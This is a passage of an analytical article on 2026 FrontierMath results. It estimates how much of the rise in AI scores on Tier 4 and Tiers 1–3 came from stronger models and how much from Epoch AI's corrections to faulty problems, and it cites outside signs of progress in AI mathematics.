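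AI Digest could still reject the score, because its rules require that a system cost no more than people who do the work equally well. That condition made o3's score very hard to judge, but Astra will probably meet it. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra. An expert paid $50 an hour costs $2,000 a week, and some Tier 4 problems take experts weeks. One week of that pay would buy 40 million output tokens for a problem, forty times the limit that Epoch AI sets for the whole conversation.

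A better objection is that the revised problems may not be of "comparable difficulty", since scores rose sharply after Epoch AI removed seven of the tier's 50 problems and repaired twelve. But rejecting a right answer is a flaw in a problem and doesn't make it harder in the sense the rule intends, so the repaired set can be just as hard. GPT-6 Astra would also have a high score on the problems Epoch AI left unchanged, since it missed only one in the whole private set.

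Tier 4 has only one unsolved problem left, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. Two days before OpenAI launched Astra, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Requiring a proof addresses the complaint that solvers can guess an answer without proving it. But because this very different kind of test is also called FrontierMath, a question for 2027 or later that doesn't specify the tier or set would be even harder to settle than Polymarket's.

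### Better models or corrected problems

Comparing the same models on both versions would show most clearly how much of the rise in scores came from the change of version and how much from better models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI retested a selection of notable models on version 2. Much can also be worked out from the record scores and the number of problems that changed.

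Where the problems stayed the same, scores rose because the systems improved. From January to mid-May, the record on Tiers 1–3 rose from 40.7% to 52.4%, a gain of 34 problems. On Tier 4 it doubled, from 9 problems to GPT-5.4 Pro's 18. On version 2, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75% on Tier 4, probably 31 of the 41 problems. Fable 5 solved 36 and Astra 40, so the leading systems gained about nine problems on the same set.

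#### Tier 4

The jump between the versions is harder to split between better models and corrected problems, but the Tier 4 results give minimum version 1 scores for Fable 5 and Astra. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in the tier, so at least 29 of the 41 private ones are unchanged. Fable 5 got five of the 41 wrong, so it solved at least 24 of the unchanged problems. The same answers would have earned it at least 24 out of 48, or 50%, on version 1, compared with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%. By the same argument, Astra would have scored at least 28 out of 48, or 58%.

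The score rose about 79 points, from 19% in January to Astra's 97.6%. At least 40 of those points come from better systems, since Astra would have reached 58% without any corrections. The other 39 could come from better systems or from the corrections.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that the repairs had a large effect on scores. On Tiers 1–3 of version 1 it scored less than 2 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, so its Tier 4 score on that version was probably also about 38%, or 18 problems. Solving those 18 and all 12 repaired problems would give it 30 out of 41, or 73%, close to its actual score of about 75%. Unless GPT-5.5 was much stronger on Tier 4 than on the other tiers, it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI repaired, and the corrections alone raised its score by about 35 points.

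The repairs account for much less of Anthropic's progress. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, which is at most 4 problems. Adding all 12 repaired problems would give it 16 out of 41, or 39%. Fable 5 scored 88%, which is 49 points higher, so at least that much of the difference between the two models did not come from the repairs.

#### Tiers 1–3

The same argument doesn't work for the base set, because Epoch AI changed so many of its problems. At least 162 of the 285 private problems are unchanged, and Fable 5 got about 37 of the 285 wrong. If all its errors were on unchanged problems, it would be guaranteed only about 125 correct answers out of the old 290, or 43%. GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored more than that on version 1.

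An estimate has to assume how often GPT-5.5 Pro got credit for faulty problems. If it never did, it solved about 92% of the sound ones, and if it did so a quarter of the time, it solved about 73%. Those are also rough estimates of its score on version 2, provided that the repaired problems are as hard as the others. The rise in the record from 40.7% to 87% then divides as follows:

| Part of the rise on Tiers 1–3 | Points |
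|---|---|
| Better models on version 1, January to mid-May | 12 |
| Corrected problems | 21 to 35 |
| Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 to 14 |

The corrections therefore account for between just under half and three quarters of the rise. Their share could be lower if GPT-5.5 Pro got credit on more than a quarter of the faulty problems, which would leave more of the rise to Fable 5.

#### Evidence from outside the benchmark

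Results outside FrontierMath also point to a large improvement in AI mathematics in 2026. In August, Cotra scored the qualitative predictions she had made in January on Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged mathematics to be "clearly well ahead" of them. She had given AI systems about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year. In July, several systems got perfect marks on the whole competition.

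She had also given them about a 20% chance of writing from scratch a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. AI agents had since found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. She said they had beaten the prediction "in spirit", but several people objected that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper. Across all her categories, which also included video and game design, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

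Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI help rose over the same months, from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI, but that alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold rise in four months.
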